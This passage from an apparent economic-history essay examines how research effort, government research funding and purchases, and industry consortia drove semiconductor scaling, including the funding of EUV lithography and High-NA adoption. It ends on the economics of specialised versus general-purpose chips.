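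Even with a β of 1, density would rise about 4.5-fold in those fifteen years, and growth would take about 45 years of flat effort to fall to 2 per cent a year. Gains would fall to near zero within a few years only if most research stopped or scaling reached a physical limit.

The trend's defender makes the stronger case if research effort stays flat for five years, but the weaker one if it stays flat for twenty. Part of his case is about price-performance, which can improve without greater density through better chip packaging or cheaper data centres. He also pointed out that chip research takes many years to produce results, so much of the progress funded by the boom of the 2020s may still be to come.

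If spending on AI chips levels off, research effort could still grow, or it could shrink. Makers of phones and other devices also pay for better transistors, as the sceptical commenter conceded, so total research could keep growing. But a plateau in AI orders could also sharply reduce foundries' orders for new machines. If equipment makers cut research in line with their sales, part of the research on density would shrink. The halved-effort scenario would then be a better guide for those companies than the flat-effort one, although foundries might make up some of the lost research.

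### Delays, factories and lost teams

The equation includes no delays, but firms commit to a process node years before they sell chips made on it. In the first years of a slump, density would probably stay closer to its old path than the table suggests, and part of the loss would come after spending had recovered. For a five-year pause, this timing could matter as much as the value of β.

The equation also leaves out the cost of a factory. It describes the density that engineers know how to achieve, but a company still has to build a plant that can produce it. If each generation of plant costs more than the last and the chip market stops growing, a foundry might postpone a working process because too few customers would share the cost. The density of chips on sale would then fall behind what laboratories can achieve.

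The equation also omits physical limits, a serious gap for long forecasts. With any constant β, density can rise forever as long as research continues, but real transistors are made of atoms and cannot shrink indefinitely. As engineers approach a limit, β could rise steeply, and estimates from the years when transistors were much larger would do little to predict this. Additional spending would then raise density less than the equation predicts, but a spending cut would also slow progress less.

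The equation also treats research effort as something an industry can cut and then restore at will. In the original case, with a β of 0.2, restoring the old budget after five years at half effort would immediately return growth to 30 per cent a year. In practice, engineers who lose their jobs find other work, and much of what they know about a process was never written down. A chip equipment maker that dissolved a team during a slump might need years to rebuild it before the team could improve on its earlier work.

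## What did governments contribute, as funders of research and as buyers?

Bloom and colleagues measured research effort from company budgets, which leaves out government-funded research in universities and public laboratories. Since the 1950s, governments have supported the chip industry in two ways that histories often merge. They have paid for research, which adds to technical knowledge, as in technology-push, and they have bought chips, which enlarges the market, as in demand-pull.

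Governments also take on more of the risk when they fund research than when they buy chips. Under a research contract, the government pays even if the work fails. As a buyer, it pays only for chips that work, so the company has to risk its own money first. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, compares the prospect of large military orders to a prize that led Texas Instruments to fund its own research.

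### The first buyers of integrated circuits

An integrated circuit puts many transistors and their connections on one piece of silicon. Previously, engineers wired separate transistors together, and one bad joint could stop a whole system. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce of Fairchild devised the first practical integrated circuits in 1958 and 1959. Noyce's version was easier to manufacture because it used the planar process, which builds up transistors in flat layers. His colleague Jean Hoerni had invented the process to improve ordinary transistors.

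Langlois and Steinmueller write in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996* that neither company's project received government support. Mowery is slightly more cautious and writes that the military supported little of Kilby's research. But it was well known that the armed forces wanted small, reliable electronics and would pay a lot for them.

The Air Force soon began to pay for development. According to War on the Rocks, the Air Force paid Texas Instruments to build two equivalent computers, one from 9,000 separate components and the other from 587 integrated circuits, and then funded production in quantity. Texas Instruments, Westinghouse and RCA worked on Minuteman II, a nuclear missile that was the first major military use of integrated circuits. Fairchild avoided military markets but became the main supplier of circuits for the Apollo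 moon programme.

History of Computer Communications gives yearly figures for American shipments of integrated circuits. Subtracting the government's purchases from the total leaves those of all other buyers:

| Year | Government purchases, millions of dollars | All other purchases, millions of dollars | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
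| 1965 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

The exact shares are uncertain. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) put the military share of 1964 sales at about 65 per cent, and Mowery puts the government's share at 55 per cent for 1965. In all three sources, the government was at first the only customer, and in both of the longer series it had lost its majority by the end of the 1960s. In 1969, computer makers bought 44 per cent of integrated circuits and the government 36 per cent, according to Mowery.

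The government's share fell between 1965 and 1968 even though its purchases doubled, because purchases by other buyers rose about ninefold, from 22 to 197 million dollars.

Commercial buyers came in because prices had fallen sharply. Electronics World reported that many early circuits cost more than $100, and that by late 1965 manufacturers could buy some types for $1. Langlois and Steinmueller report that the average price of a single silicon transistor also fell, from $17.81 in 1957 to $11.27 in 1960, $4.39 in 1962, $2.65 in 1963, $1.46 in 1964 and $0.86 in 1965.

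Mowery thinks that military orders caused much of the fall in circuit prices by giving manufacturers production experience. He cites an estimate that each doubling of cumulative output cut the cost of early semiconductor devices by 20 to 30 per cent. At 25 per cent, a tenfold fall in cost takes eight doublings, or 256 times as much cumulative output. To gain that experience, manufacturers needed buyers for the expensive early units. Few commercial customers would have paid 100 dollars for a circuit when they could wire together transistors for much less, but missile designers would, because weight and reliability mattered more to them than price.

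The transistor prices fit this explanation but can't confirm it. Between 1957 and 1965, the average price of a silicon transistor fell by about 29 per cent for each doubling of cumulative output since the start of 1957. But the planar process arrived in the middle of that period and competition increased, so, as with the DRAM data, invention and shrinking markups pushed prices down along with experience.

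### Would the market have come anyway?

Neither Western Europe nor Japan had a military market like the American one, so they offer a rough comparison. European companies sold mostly to makers of consumer and industrial goods, for which germanium, an older transistor material, was good enough. These companies stayed competitive in germanium until at least 1964 but fell behind in integrated circuits. Langlois and Steinmueller attribute much of this gap to the lack of military and computer customers.

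Japan's semiconductor industry grew without military orders. Its companies made transistors for portable radios, and Japan exported more semiconductors than it imported from 1956 to 1968. But these companies relied on foreign technology and did almost no basic research, and their specialization in radio transistors became a handicap when silicon began to replace germanium. Military demand therefore seems to have mattered most for getting early silicon devices into production. The three regions differed in company structure and trade policy as well, so we can't tell from comparing them how many years the military orders saved.

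The computer industry, which replaced the government as the main buyer of chips, had itself grown partly with public money. Mowery cites an estimate that federal funds paid for 59 per cent of the computer research at seven large American companies between 1949 and 1959. When IBM was deciding whether to put its 650 computer into full production, it expected to sell 250 machines, 50 of them to the government. It eventually sold 1,800. Counting only the government's direct chip purchases therefore understates its influence on demand.

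The government's influence as a buyer shrank quickly as the market grew. By Mowery's figures, the government accounted for 55 per cent of integrated circuit purchases in 1965 and 10 per cent in 1978. If innovation responded equally to market size in both years, halving government purchases would have reduced innovation less than a fifth as much in 1978 as in 1965.

### Research contracts that backed the wrong designs

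Research funding has a worse record than purchasing in this early period. The government funded about a quarter of American semiconductor research in the late 1950s. The Army, Navy and Air Force each ran a programme to make electronics smaller, and Langlois and Steinmueller judge that all the technologies these programmes promoted failed. Between 1959 and 1964, the government spent 32 million dollars on research into integrated circuits, 70 per cent of it from the Air Force. From 1962 to 1964 alone, it bought circuits worth 54 million dollars.

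Single transistors had a similar history. The government spent $5 million on research into silicon transistors, but private work at Texas Instruments produced the successful one. The military also helped pay for transistor production lines, but the planar process soon made most of them obsolete.

Research contracts and purchase orders went mostly to different companies. In 1959, Western Electric and eight established makers of vacuum tubes received 78 per cent of the government's semiconductor research money, although they made only 37 per cent of semiconductor sales. Newer companies received the rest of the research money but made 69 per cent of sales to the military. Officials awarding research contracts had to guess who would succeed and chose companies they knew, while officials buying parts could test what each company delivered.

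Military buyers also spread knowledge between companies. They usually required a second supplier for each circuit, so that a production problem at one company would not delay a weapon. To make an identical part, the second company had to learn the first one's design and some of its manufacturing methods.

Langlois writes in *Computers and Semiconductors* that scholars agree almost unanimously that public purchases mattered far more than public research funding. I think this is right about integrated circuits, but the judgement relies partly on hindsight. Nobody knew in 1958 which approach to miniaturization would work, and many private attempts failed too. Public research also produced general knowledge that one company's success does not reveal. American radar researchers studied germanium during the war, and the Army kept funding a germanium group at Purdue University afterwards. In June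 1948, about half a year after Bell Labs invented the transistor, an Army official thought the Purdue group was probably six months from the same discovery.

Public money also trained engineers. Between 1985 and 1996, about 56 per cent of graduate students in computer science and electrical engineering at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley had at least some federal support. A larger supply of engineers lets every company do more research with the same budget, whether or not any particular project succeeds.

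By the 1980s, the Department of Defense was too small a customer to steer the industry. It started the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme in 1980 because military chips had fallen behind commercial ones. The department planned to spend a little over 200 million dollars over six years but spent nearly 900 million over ten, and Mowery concludes that the programme failed to meet its objectives. The Advisory Group on Electron Devices (1992), which advised the department, complained that the programme had absorbed virtually all the department's silicon research money, and that support for silicon largely stopped when the programme ended.

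The Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) gives a more favourable assessment, crediting the programme with encouraging chipmakers to do more long-term research. However, commercial competition in the 1980s gave chipmakers strong reasons to do so even without the programme.

### The FinFET, from grant to product

The FinFET is a better example of the benefits of public research. In a conventional flat transistor, an electrode called the gate lies on top of the silicon and switches the current beneath it on and off. If the transistor is very short, current leaks through the deeper silicon, where the gate has little control. A FinFET raises the silicon into a thin fin and wraps the gate around it, so that all of the current flows close to the gate.

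In 1996, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) asked researchers to propose transistors smaller than 25 nanometres, when the smallest features in commercial production were more than ten times as large. It funded a group at Berkeley led by Chenming Hu, which demonstrated fin-shaped transistors in the late 1990s. Intel announced its first process for mass-producing such transistors in 2011 and began selling processors made with it in 2012.

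No chip company needed a FinFET in 1996, because flat transistors could still be improved for years. DARPA could fund FinFET research without waiting for a customer, but it did not pay for the factories. In 2010, Intel announced plans to spend $6 billion to $8 billion on American plants for its next generation of manufacturing, which introduced the FinFET.

The idea also had a source outside the public grant. Digh Hisamoto, an engineer at Hitachi, had helped build a fin-shaped transistor in Japan in 1989 and later joined the Berkeley project. Without DARPA, a company might still have developed the device, though probably later, when flat transistors began to fail. Public laboratories also did early work on EUV lithography.

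A cut in exploratory research during a five-year slump might not affect the chips on sale until ten or fifteen years later, given how long the FinFET took to reach the market.

Credit for such research is hard to assign. According to DARPA's anniversary history, RISC processors, which use a small set of simple instructions, came out of the agency's programme on very large integrated circuits and led graphics performance to grow by 55 per cent a year. But smaller transistors and demand from video game buyers also drove graphics performance, and DARPA has an incentive to overstate its own contribution.

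### SEMATECH

In the mid-1980s, Japanese companies overtook American ones in world chip sales. Fourteen American companies with more than 80 per cent of the country's manufacturing capacity responded in 1987 by founding SEMATECH, a non-profit research consortium. Its budget was about 200 million dollars a year, half of it from the Department of Defense. Whetsell, Siciliano and colleagues (2019), in *Government as Network Catalyst*, report that public funding continued at 100 million dollars a year until 1996, or about a billion dollars in total.

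SEMATECH's founders meant to develop manufacturing methods together and share them. This never worked, because the members competed with one another and did not want to give away what they knew best. SEMATECH turned instead to cooperation between chipmakers and their equipment suppliers. It also helped both sides agree on roadmaps, which set out what each part of the technology should be able to do over the next five years.

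Roadmaps coordinate the timing of companies' investments, which neither a larger market nor better science does alone. A new process node needs new lithography machines, light-sensitive chemicals and measuring tools at about the same time. A company that has its part ready three years early earns nothing from it until the others catch up, so a shared timetable makes each investment less risky.

American companies recovered in the 1990s, but Mowery calls SEMATECH's part in this controversial. Japanese chipmakers were declining for other reasons, and new South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers bought a lot of American equipment. Some important American equipment makers went out of business despite SEMATECH's help, and members did not always buy the machines whose development they had supported. Three of the fourteen founders left in 1991 and 1992. But most members kept paying after the public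 money stopped, which suggests they found the cooperation useful.

Langlois is harsher, concluding that cooperative research policy was never effective in either the United States or Japan, although it did strengthen equipment makers. That exception is important for transistor scaling because equipment makers do much of the research on new nodes.

In a 1996 evaluation of SEMATECH, Irwin and Klenow estimated that membership led companies to cut their own research spending by a total of about 300 million dollars a year. Public money may have replaced private money, but Irwin and Klenow thought it more likely that members had stopped duplicating one another's work. If so, a shrinking industry could protect some of its progress by pooling research, though SEMATECH's early failure suggests that companies would pool only research on which they don't compete.

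Whetsell and colleagues argue that SEMATECH may have had a less direct effect. Companies looking for research partners tend to choose companies that already have many, and a government can speed up this process by bringing a few central companies together. They studied alliances among 451 organisations between 1987 and 1999. More alliances would not necessarily lead to better chips.

### Neither push nor pull?

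In *Scaling Moore's Wall*, a doctoral dissertation on the industry's institutions, Khan (2017) argues that neither technology-push nor demand-pull explains how scaling lasted so long. Khan builds on Dosi's idea that engineers share a paradigm, in this case the silicon integrated circuit. Companies, government agencies and research consortia organised themselves around the expectation that Moore's law would continue, and their plans helped make it true. On this view, progress depended on what engineers believed was possible as well as on science and sales.

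Khan also uses the concept of a "presumptive anomaly" from Edward Constant, a historian of the jet engine. It means a scientific reason to think that a technology that works well today will fail under future conditions. Engineers may look for a replacement before any customer complains. In the early 2000s, calculations about the limits of future transistors led chip companies to set up the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative, which funded university research into entirely new kinds of switch. The initiative coordinated the research successfully, but by 2017 nobody had found a successor to the silicon transistor.

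This is good evidence that demand does not create knowledge by itself. The chip market was huge, the companies knew what they needed, and they had organised a search for it. But it doesn't show that institutions could sustain scaling without a large market. Roadmaps set out what companies should develop and when, but the companies still had to pay for it out of sales. I would treat institutions as a third influence, which helps companies achieve more with the same money and knowledge. A long slump could damage these institutions if members stopped paying their dues.

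Mowery also combines push and pull, concluding that federal policy worked because it supported both the supply of knowledge and the demand for early products, even though nobody had planned it as a whole. Antitrust policy also helped new companies enter, because AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, settled a government lawsuit in 1956 and then licensed its transistor patents cheaply to everyone. Mowery contrasts this record with American energy research, where funding was unstable and the government did little to create demand for early versions of new technologies. He warns, however, that federal influence on chips was strongest in the first years and declined as commercial markets grew.

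### What public money has not paid for

American policy now puts more money into factories than into research. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave the Department of Commerce 39 billion dollars for manufacturing and 11 billion for research. The department promised up to 7.4 billion of the research money to Natcast, a non-profit set up to run a national chip research centre. In August 2025, it declared the agreement unlawful and moved to take back the money, which left the future of the public research programme uncertain at the start of 2026. Also in August 2025, the government agreed to take about a tenth of Intel's shares in return for 8.9 billion dollars, mostly grants it had awarded but not yet paid.

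Governments have started semiconductor technologies that had no commercial market. They bought integrated circuits when the chips were too expensive for anyone else, and they funded research on the FinFET long before chipmakers needed one. Both commitments were small by the industry's later standards. Government purchases of integrated circuits from 1962 to 1968 totaled about 400 million dollars.

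Government funding has not paid for the long series of process nodes that followed. SEMATECH's members contributed about 1 per cent of their sales and the government matched them, so even this large programme added only about 1 per cent of sales to the industry's resources. If AI orders collapsed, a government could keep university groups and some equipment research going for a similar sum. To replace the lost demand as well, it would have to buy enormous numbers of chips it had no use for, or pay companies directly to develop nodes and build factories for customers who might not return.

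## Who paid for extreme ultraviolet lithography, and when?

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography took more than thirty years to get from the first laboratory images to a product on sale, and its funders changed several times. Governments funded some of the early research, as they did for the FinFET. Chipmakers and equipment makers paid for most of the later development, long before AI companies became important customers.

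Lithography is the printing step in chipmaking. A machine projects the pattern on a plate, called a mask, onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical, called a resist. Factories repeat this step dozens of times on each wafer. Transistors can't be made much smaller than the smallest features the machine can print.

### Why shorter wavelengths print finer patterns

Light spreads out after passing through a small opening, which blurs the projected image. Short wavelengths spread less than long ones. The smallest pattern a machine can print is

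feature size = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Feature size here means half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture measures the width of the cone of light that the optics focus, and a wider cone gives a sharper image. The factor k₁ stands for everything else that affects sharpness, including the mask and the resist. It cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *EUV Lithography Science* uses that value in its formula for the lab's experimental machines.

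| Type of machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Smallest feature at k₁ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ultraviolet, with water between lens and wafer | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6 nm |

EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than the light used in older machines, but the first EUV machines print features only about 3.5 times finer because their mirrors focus a much narrower cone of light.

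Chipmakers can also get below 36 nm with the older light by printing some lines in one exposure and the lines between them in another. By 2010 they could make 22 nm features this way, according to *How ASML took over the world* in Works in Progress. The extra steps take time and add defects. VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, cites an ASML estimate that a 7 nm chip needs 34 lithography steps with deep ultraviolet light and nine with EUV. For years, EUV therefore had to compete on cost with a method that already worked.

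### Tin droplets, mirrors and masks

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has many thin layers, which together reflect much more EUV light than a single surface would. Even so, if each mirror reflects 70 per cent of the light, less than 3 per cent is left after ten mirrors. The mask is also a mirror, and a defect in it can spoil every chip printed with it. The resist has to react to the little light that arrives and still form sharp lines.

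The light source caused the longest delay. A laser hits each droplet of molten tin twice, 50,000 times a second, and turns it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. In *Making EUV*, a company history published by ASML, Hofman (2022) recounts that engineers had some early success and then struggled for years to reach 250 watts, the power needed to print 125 wafers an hour.

Power mattered because it determined the cost of each wafer. Suppose a machine costs 120 million dollars and runs for 35,000 hours before it wears out. At 125 wafers an hour, its purchase price adds about 27 dollars to each exposure, or about 250 dollars to a wafer that needs nine. At a tenth of the power, the machine would work at a tenth of the speed, and the same nine exposures would cost about 2,500 dollars. A machine could therefore print perfect patterns and still be too expensive for a factory to use.

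### The first money

In the mid-1980s, Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT read a paper on new multilayer mirrors and realised that they might make extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography possible. SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita* recounts that he reported the first EUV images at a meeting in 1986, to a very sceptical audience. Researchers at Bell Labs asked the US government for money the same year. According to VerWey, the reviewers rejected the idea partly because they thought silicon chips would never need features as small as 100 nm.

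*Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998) traces the EUV work at American weapons laboratories to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme of the 1980s. In 1987 a visiting professor asked Andrew Hawryluk, a researcher at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whether his group could do anything useful with its results. Hawryluk spent his Christmas holiday writing a 30-page paper on lithography.

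The Livermore group's work is close to pure technology-push, since the group had a technique and then looked for a use. NTT's case is more mixed, because the company expected chips to need a successor to existing lithography and so was already looking for one.

Larger sums followed in the 1990s. DARPA spent about a billion dollars on an advanced lithography programme that ran from 1991 to 2005, and an unknown part of that went to EUV. In 1992, Intel's chief executive, Andy Grove, approved 200 million dollars for EUV research inside the company. The Department of Energy began funding a national EUV programme in 1994 but soon stopped because its own budget was shrinking. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that the national laboratories had spent only about 25 million dollars on advanced lithography with companies since the early 1990s.

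### Intel's consortium

Intel kept the American researchers together with temporary funding and asked other chipmakers to share the cost. When they hesitated, Intel set up a company, EUV LLC, and sold stakes in it. Motorola and AMD had joined by September 1997, when the partners announced a three-year, $250 million agreement with three national laboratories.

Schacht and McLoughlin write that all of this money would go to the laboratories. But at the launch, Energy Secretary Federico Peña said that 130 million dollars would cover the laboratories' expenses and the other 120 million would consist of materials, equipment and the companies' own staff (Intel, *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Conference Call*, 1997). Gordon Moore said at the same event that the laboratories would otherwise have dropped the programme.

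Intel was taking a risk. In the same year, a SEMATECH task force ranked EUV fourth among the candidates to replace existing lithography. IBM was working on X-rays, while Bell Labs and Nikon, a Japanese maker of lithography machines, were working on electron beams. From 1998, governments in Japan and Europe helped pay for their own EUV consortia. ASML led the European one and joined EUV LLC in 1999, after promising to build a factory in the United States and buy 55 per cent of its components there.

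*EUV LLC* (Gwyn and Wurm, 2008) records that the American programme lasted six years instead of three. It built a working prototype, but chipmakers found ways to print finer patterns with deep ultraviolet light, which made EUV less urgent. EUV arrived many years late, but transistors kept shrinking in the meantime, which limits what the history of EUV can show about scaling as a whole.

World chip sales fell by 32 per cent after the dot-com crash of 2001, and many companies had less to spend on research. But Intel was still earning a lot from personal computers. In 2003 it bought 90 million dollars' worth of Nikon's bonds, partly to get Nikon to commit to EUV, and invested another 20 million in Cymer, a San Diego company that was developing light sources. EUV research survived the slump partly because one large customer, Intel, had a product that people kept buying.

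### ASML and its customers

ASML started its own EUV programme in 1997 and in 2001 assigned a small team to build a prototype. It delivered two prototypes to research centres in 2006, opened new buildings for EUV in 2009 and shipped a preproduction machine to Samsung in 2010. Hofman says the whole effort cost billions but does not separate ASML's share from its partners'. ASML and Nikon had quoted 15 to 20 million dollars per machine in 2001, but the 2010 machine cost 120 million. Nikon gave up on EUV in 2011, leaving ASML as the only supplier.

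In July 2012, ASML (2012) announced that its largest customers could buy shares in the company if they also helped pay for its research over the next five years. Intel joined first, and TSMC and Samsung followed in August.

| Customer | Stake in ASML | Paid for shares, millions of euros | Promised for research, millions of euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 15% | 2,513 | 829 |
| TSMC | 5% | 838 | 276 |
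| Samsung | 3% | 503 | 276 |
| Total | 23% | 3,854 | 1,381 |

The sums for Samsung come from ASML's announcement closing the programme (ASML, 2012). TSMC's research contribution comes from *TSMC joins ASML co-investment program* (De Maesschalck, 2012). The figure for Intel's shares is the 3,016 million euros that ASML received from Intel and Samsung together (ASML, 2012), minus Samsung's part.

Only the money in the last column paid for research. ASML passed all the money from the share sales on to its other shareholders, so the number of shares stayed about the same. VerWey writes that Intel committed 4 billion dollars and the other two a billion each to fund research and the introduction of EUV in exchange for shares, but three quarters of that money was for the shares themselves, and only the rest was research funding. VerWey also describes ASML as short of cash, which is hard to reconcile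 with its decision to give shareholders 3.85 billion euros. ASML seems to have wanted customers to share the cost and risk of research more than it wanted capital.

Only part of the research money was for EUV. Intel assigned 277 million euros to EUV and 553 million to machines for larger wafers, 450 mm across instead of 300 mm, which the industry never adopted. EUV received at most about 830 million euros, or 166 million a year, assuming all of TSMC's and Samsung's contributions went to it.

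Later in 2012, ASML offered 2.5 billion dollars for Cymer to gain control of the light source, and it completed the purchase in 2013. Like the share sales, this price overstates research spending, because the money went to Cymer's owners. ASML shipped its first production EUV machine in 2013. Chipmakers started investing heavily in EUV factories in 2018, and the first product with EUV-made chips, a Samsung phone, went on sale in 2019.

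### Why didn't ASML pay for everything itself?

ASML bore the cost of developing the machine, but much of the gain went to chipmakers and their customers. Suppose the research costs 3 billion dollars. The supplier expects to sell 100 machines at a profit of 20 million each, or 2 billion in all, so it does not go ahead. Three chipmakers would each save 2 billion by using the machines, so none would pay the full 3 billion alone. If each contributes half a billion, the supplier's share falls to 1.5 billion and the project is worthwhile for everyone.

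Each chipmaker would still prefer to let the other two pay, because ASML promised in 2012 that every chipmaker could use the results without restriction. A company that contributed nothing could buy the same machines. The reluctance Intel met in the 1990s suggests that this problem was real. EUV LLC dealt with it partly by keeping exclusive rights to the laboratories' EUV inventions, which it could license to equipment makers. In 2012 the contributors received ASML shares instead, which gave them part of the profit if the machines sold well. Intel also promised to order development and production machines in advance, which reduced ASML's risk of finishing a product that nobody bought.

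Even without competitors, a supplier that raised its prices instead of asking for help would have had to cover the costs for years before its first large sales, and chipmakers could have used multiple exposures on machines they already owned. ASML's position is much stronger now. Its gross margin reached 57.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). It can probably pay for more of its next machines from its own sales, but a fall in orders would then affect its research more directly.

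### The markets they expected

The people who paid for EUV expected to sell ordinary electronics. At the 1997 launch, Peña mentioned computers, telephones, televisions and cars, and Moore talked about making transistors ever cheaper. Intel predicted in its press release, *Government-Industry Partnership To Develop Advanced Lithography Technology* (1997), that a microprocessor in 2011 would have a billion transistors and run at more than 10 gigahertz. In 2012, ASML promised better and cheaper devices for consumers, while TSMC worried mainly about the rising cost of making wafers.

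None of these plans depended on AI. As with the early GPU, AI companies later benefited from a technology that other customers had largely paid for.

AI does, however, affect investment in the successors to extreme ultraviolet lithography. A chipmaker deciding today whether to help develop a new machine has to estimate chip sales in the 2030s, and AI accelerators make up a much larger part of such estimates now than they did in 2012.

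### High-NA EUV and the AI boom

High-NA EUV uses the same light as ordinary EUV but larger optics. Raising the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 shrinks the smallest printable feature by 40 per cent. A High-NA machine costs about 400 million dollars, compared with 200 million for an ordinary EUV machine, according to Reuters' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*.

ASML shipped its first High-NA EUV machine in 2023. Hofman reported in 2022 that the company expected volume production in 2025, but it began only in 2026, on a small scale. In July 2026, ASML announced in *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) that Intel was using the machines for certain layers of some of its laptop processors. Intel can print the same layers on ordinary EUV machines, so the product does not depend on High-NA. In September, Huang's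 *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* (2026) reported ten machines running at four customers and three more on the way.

Other chipmakers plan to start later. Samsung and SK Hynix intend to use High-NA for memory from 2028. TSMC left High-NA out of the two new processes it presented in April 2026, preferring to get more out of its existing machines, as Techzine's *ASML expects first High NA EUV based chips within a few months* reported. In September it committed to using High-NA from 2030.

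If a High-NA machine is as fast as an ordinary EUV machine and lasts as long, each of its exposures has to replace at least two ordinary ones to justify its price. Saving an exposure is worth more when demand is high, because ordinary EUV machines are scarce and the saving frees capacity for another order. In a slump, the chipmaker has idle machines it has already paid for, so a second exposure costs little more than materials and electricity. A fall in AI orders could therefore delay the use of High-NA machines even though they already exist.

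By September 2026, ASML had almost sold out of its ordinary EUV machines through 2027, and its finance chief told Reuters that the AI boom had transformed customers' mood. According to its announcement with ASML (2026), TSMC expects to use High-NA for more layers as nodes advance, mainly because AI chips need more complex transistors. A Morningstar analyst said Samsung's date for memory was earlier than the market had expected.

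This is fairly good evidence that AI demand has made chipmakers more willing to commit to High-NA, and some evidence that it has brought memory makers' plans forward. It is weaker evidence about TSMC, which had been evaluating the machines for years and might have chosen 2030 anyway. ASML also has an interest in presenting its most expensive product as necessary for AI. Even with the boom, TSMC plans to start five years after ASML once expected volume production to begin.

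### How long the money takes to show

EUV reached a product 33 years after Kinoshita's talk, 22 years after the launch of EUV LLC and seven years after the 2012 programme. After ASML shipped its first production machine, customers needed another six years to get EUV into a product. People close to the work repeatedly expected it to go faster. In 1997, Moore wanted production to begin in about 2002. A few years later, Anderson reported a target of 2005 in *Extreme ultraviolet lithography prototype unveiled*. Jos Benschop, who had started ASML's EUV programme, once predicted volume production in 2006.

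If AI spending fell in 2027 and stayed low for five years, the most important new lithography machines during those years would be ones ASML has already developed. The slump might also cut lithography research. If new research took seven years to reach factories, as it did between 2012 and 2019, the first effects of the cut would appear in 2034, two years after spending had recovered. Anyone who looked only at the machines in use during the slump would conclude that the cut had done no harm.

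However, some of the work that leads to better chips happens much closer to production. Benschop told Hofman that chipmakers needed one or two process nodes to learn how to use EUV after its launch, and that they had to adapt their masks, resists and design software at the same time. A chipmaker pays for this work as it happens and also has to buy the machines. In a slump, it could stop both kinds of spending within a year or two.

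Funding cuts could also delay projects that are partly finished. ASML and TSMC want to double the width of the masks for High-NA machines, from 6 to 12 inches, which would let the machines print more wafers an hour. They are aiming for a pilot line by 2031 and production by 2033, so much of the cost is still to come. A cut in 2027 could push back those dates without affecting any chip on sale for several years.

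People would take longest to notice cuts to the earliest research. When the Department of Energy stopped paying for EUV in the 1990s, the technology was still more than twenty years from a product. If Intel had let the researchers disperse, chip buyers might not have noticed any effect until the late 2010s, when printing the finest patterns with the older deep ultraviolet light had become slow and expensive.

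## Does market size decide which kinds of chip get designed?

The same lithography machine can print phone processors, memory or AI accelerators, and chip designers decide what pattern it prints. They can design a general-purpose chip, such as a laptop's central processor (CPU), which runs any program. Or they can design a specialised one, which does a few kinds of calculation faster and with less electricity but has fewer possible buyers. Every design has a large fixed cost, so market size should strongly influence this choice.

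For decades, general-purpose chips prevailed over specialized ones, even when a customer asked for a specialized chip. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, recount that in 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel for a chip that could only run a calculator. Intel designed a programmable processor instead. It went on sale in 1971 as the 4004, and other buyers could adapt it to new uses by changing the software.

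### Why general chips stopped getting faster

Smaller transistors used to be faster transistors. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. The power that a transistor uses for switching is

power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Capacitance is the charge a transistor needs per volt, and frequency is how often it switches. If engineers shrink every dimension of the transistor and lower its voltage by 30 per cent, its capacitance also falls by 30 per cent and it can switch about 1.4 times as often. Its power and area both fall by about half. A chip of the same size can then hold twice as many transistors and run 1.4 times as fast without getting hotter. This relationship is called Dennard scaling.

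Dennard scaling ended around 2004 because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage without transistors leaking too much current. At a constant voltage, the same shrink raises the heat from each square millimetre by about 40 per cent at the old frequency and doubles it at the higher frequency. Transistors kept shrinking, but clock speeds stalled. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* points out that moving a design to a 2 nm process still does not automatically make it faster.

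While Dennard scaling lasted, anyone who wanted a faster computer could wait for one. *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that this made chip designers cautious about specialised chips, which the next general chip could soon overtake. Scientists who built their own machines faced the same risk. The physicists behind *Ianus*, a computer built for particular research problems, wanted it to stay ahead of ordinary processors for at least a few years after it was finished.

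After 2004, designers had more transistors than they could run at full speed without overheating the chip, so circuits that waste less energy became more attractive. According to *Arch2030* (2016), a specialised circuit can be up to 10,000 times as energy-efficient per operation as software on a general-purpose chip.

### When does a specialised chip pay?

Thompson and Spanuth compare one specialised chip with the series of general chips that the same money would buy. They assume that designing the specialised chip on an older, cheaper process costs $30 million, and that a chip of either kind costs $50 to make. They also assume that each general chip carries another $50 in fixed costs and that its owner replaces it after four years.

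Suppose the specialised chip is ten times as fast as a general chip and its maker sells 167,000 of them. Design adds 180 dollars to the cost of each specialised chip, bringing it to 230 dollars, compared with 100 for a general chip. For the same money, a buyer could use 2.3 general chips in succession over 9.2 years. If general chips improve by 48 per cent a year, they overtake the specialised chip after about six years and are 37 times as fast as today's after 9.2 years. Their average speed over that period is about ten times today's, so the two choices are equally good and 167,000 is the break-even volume.

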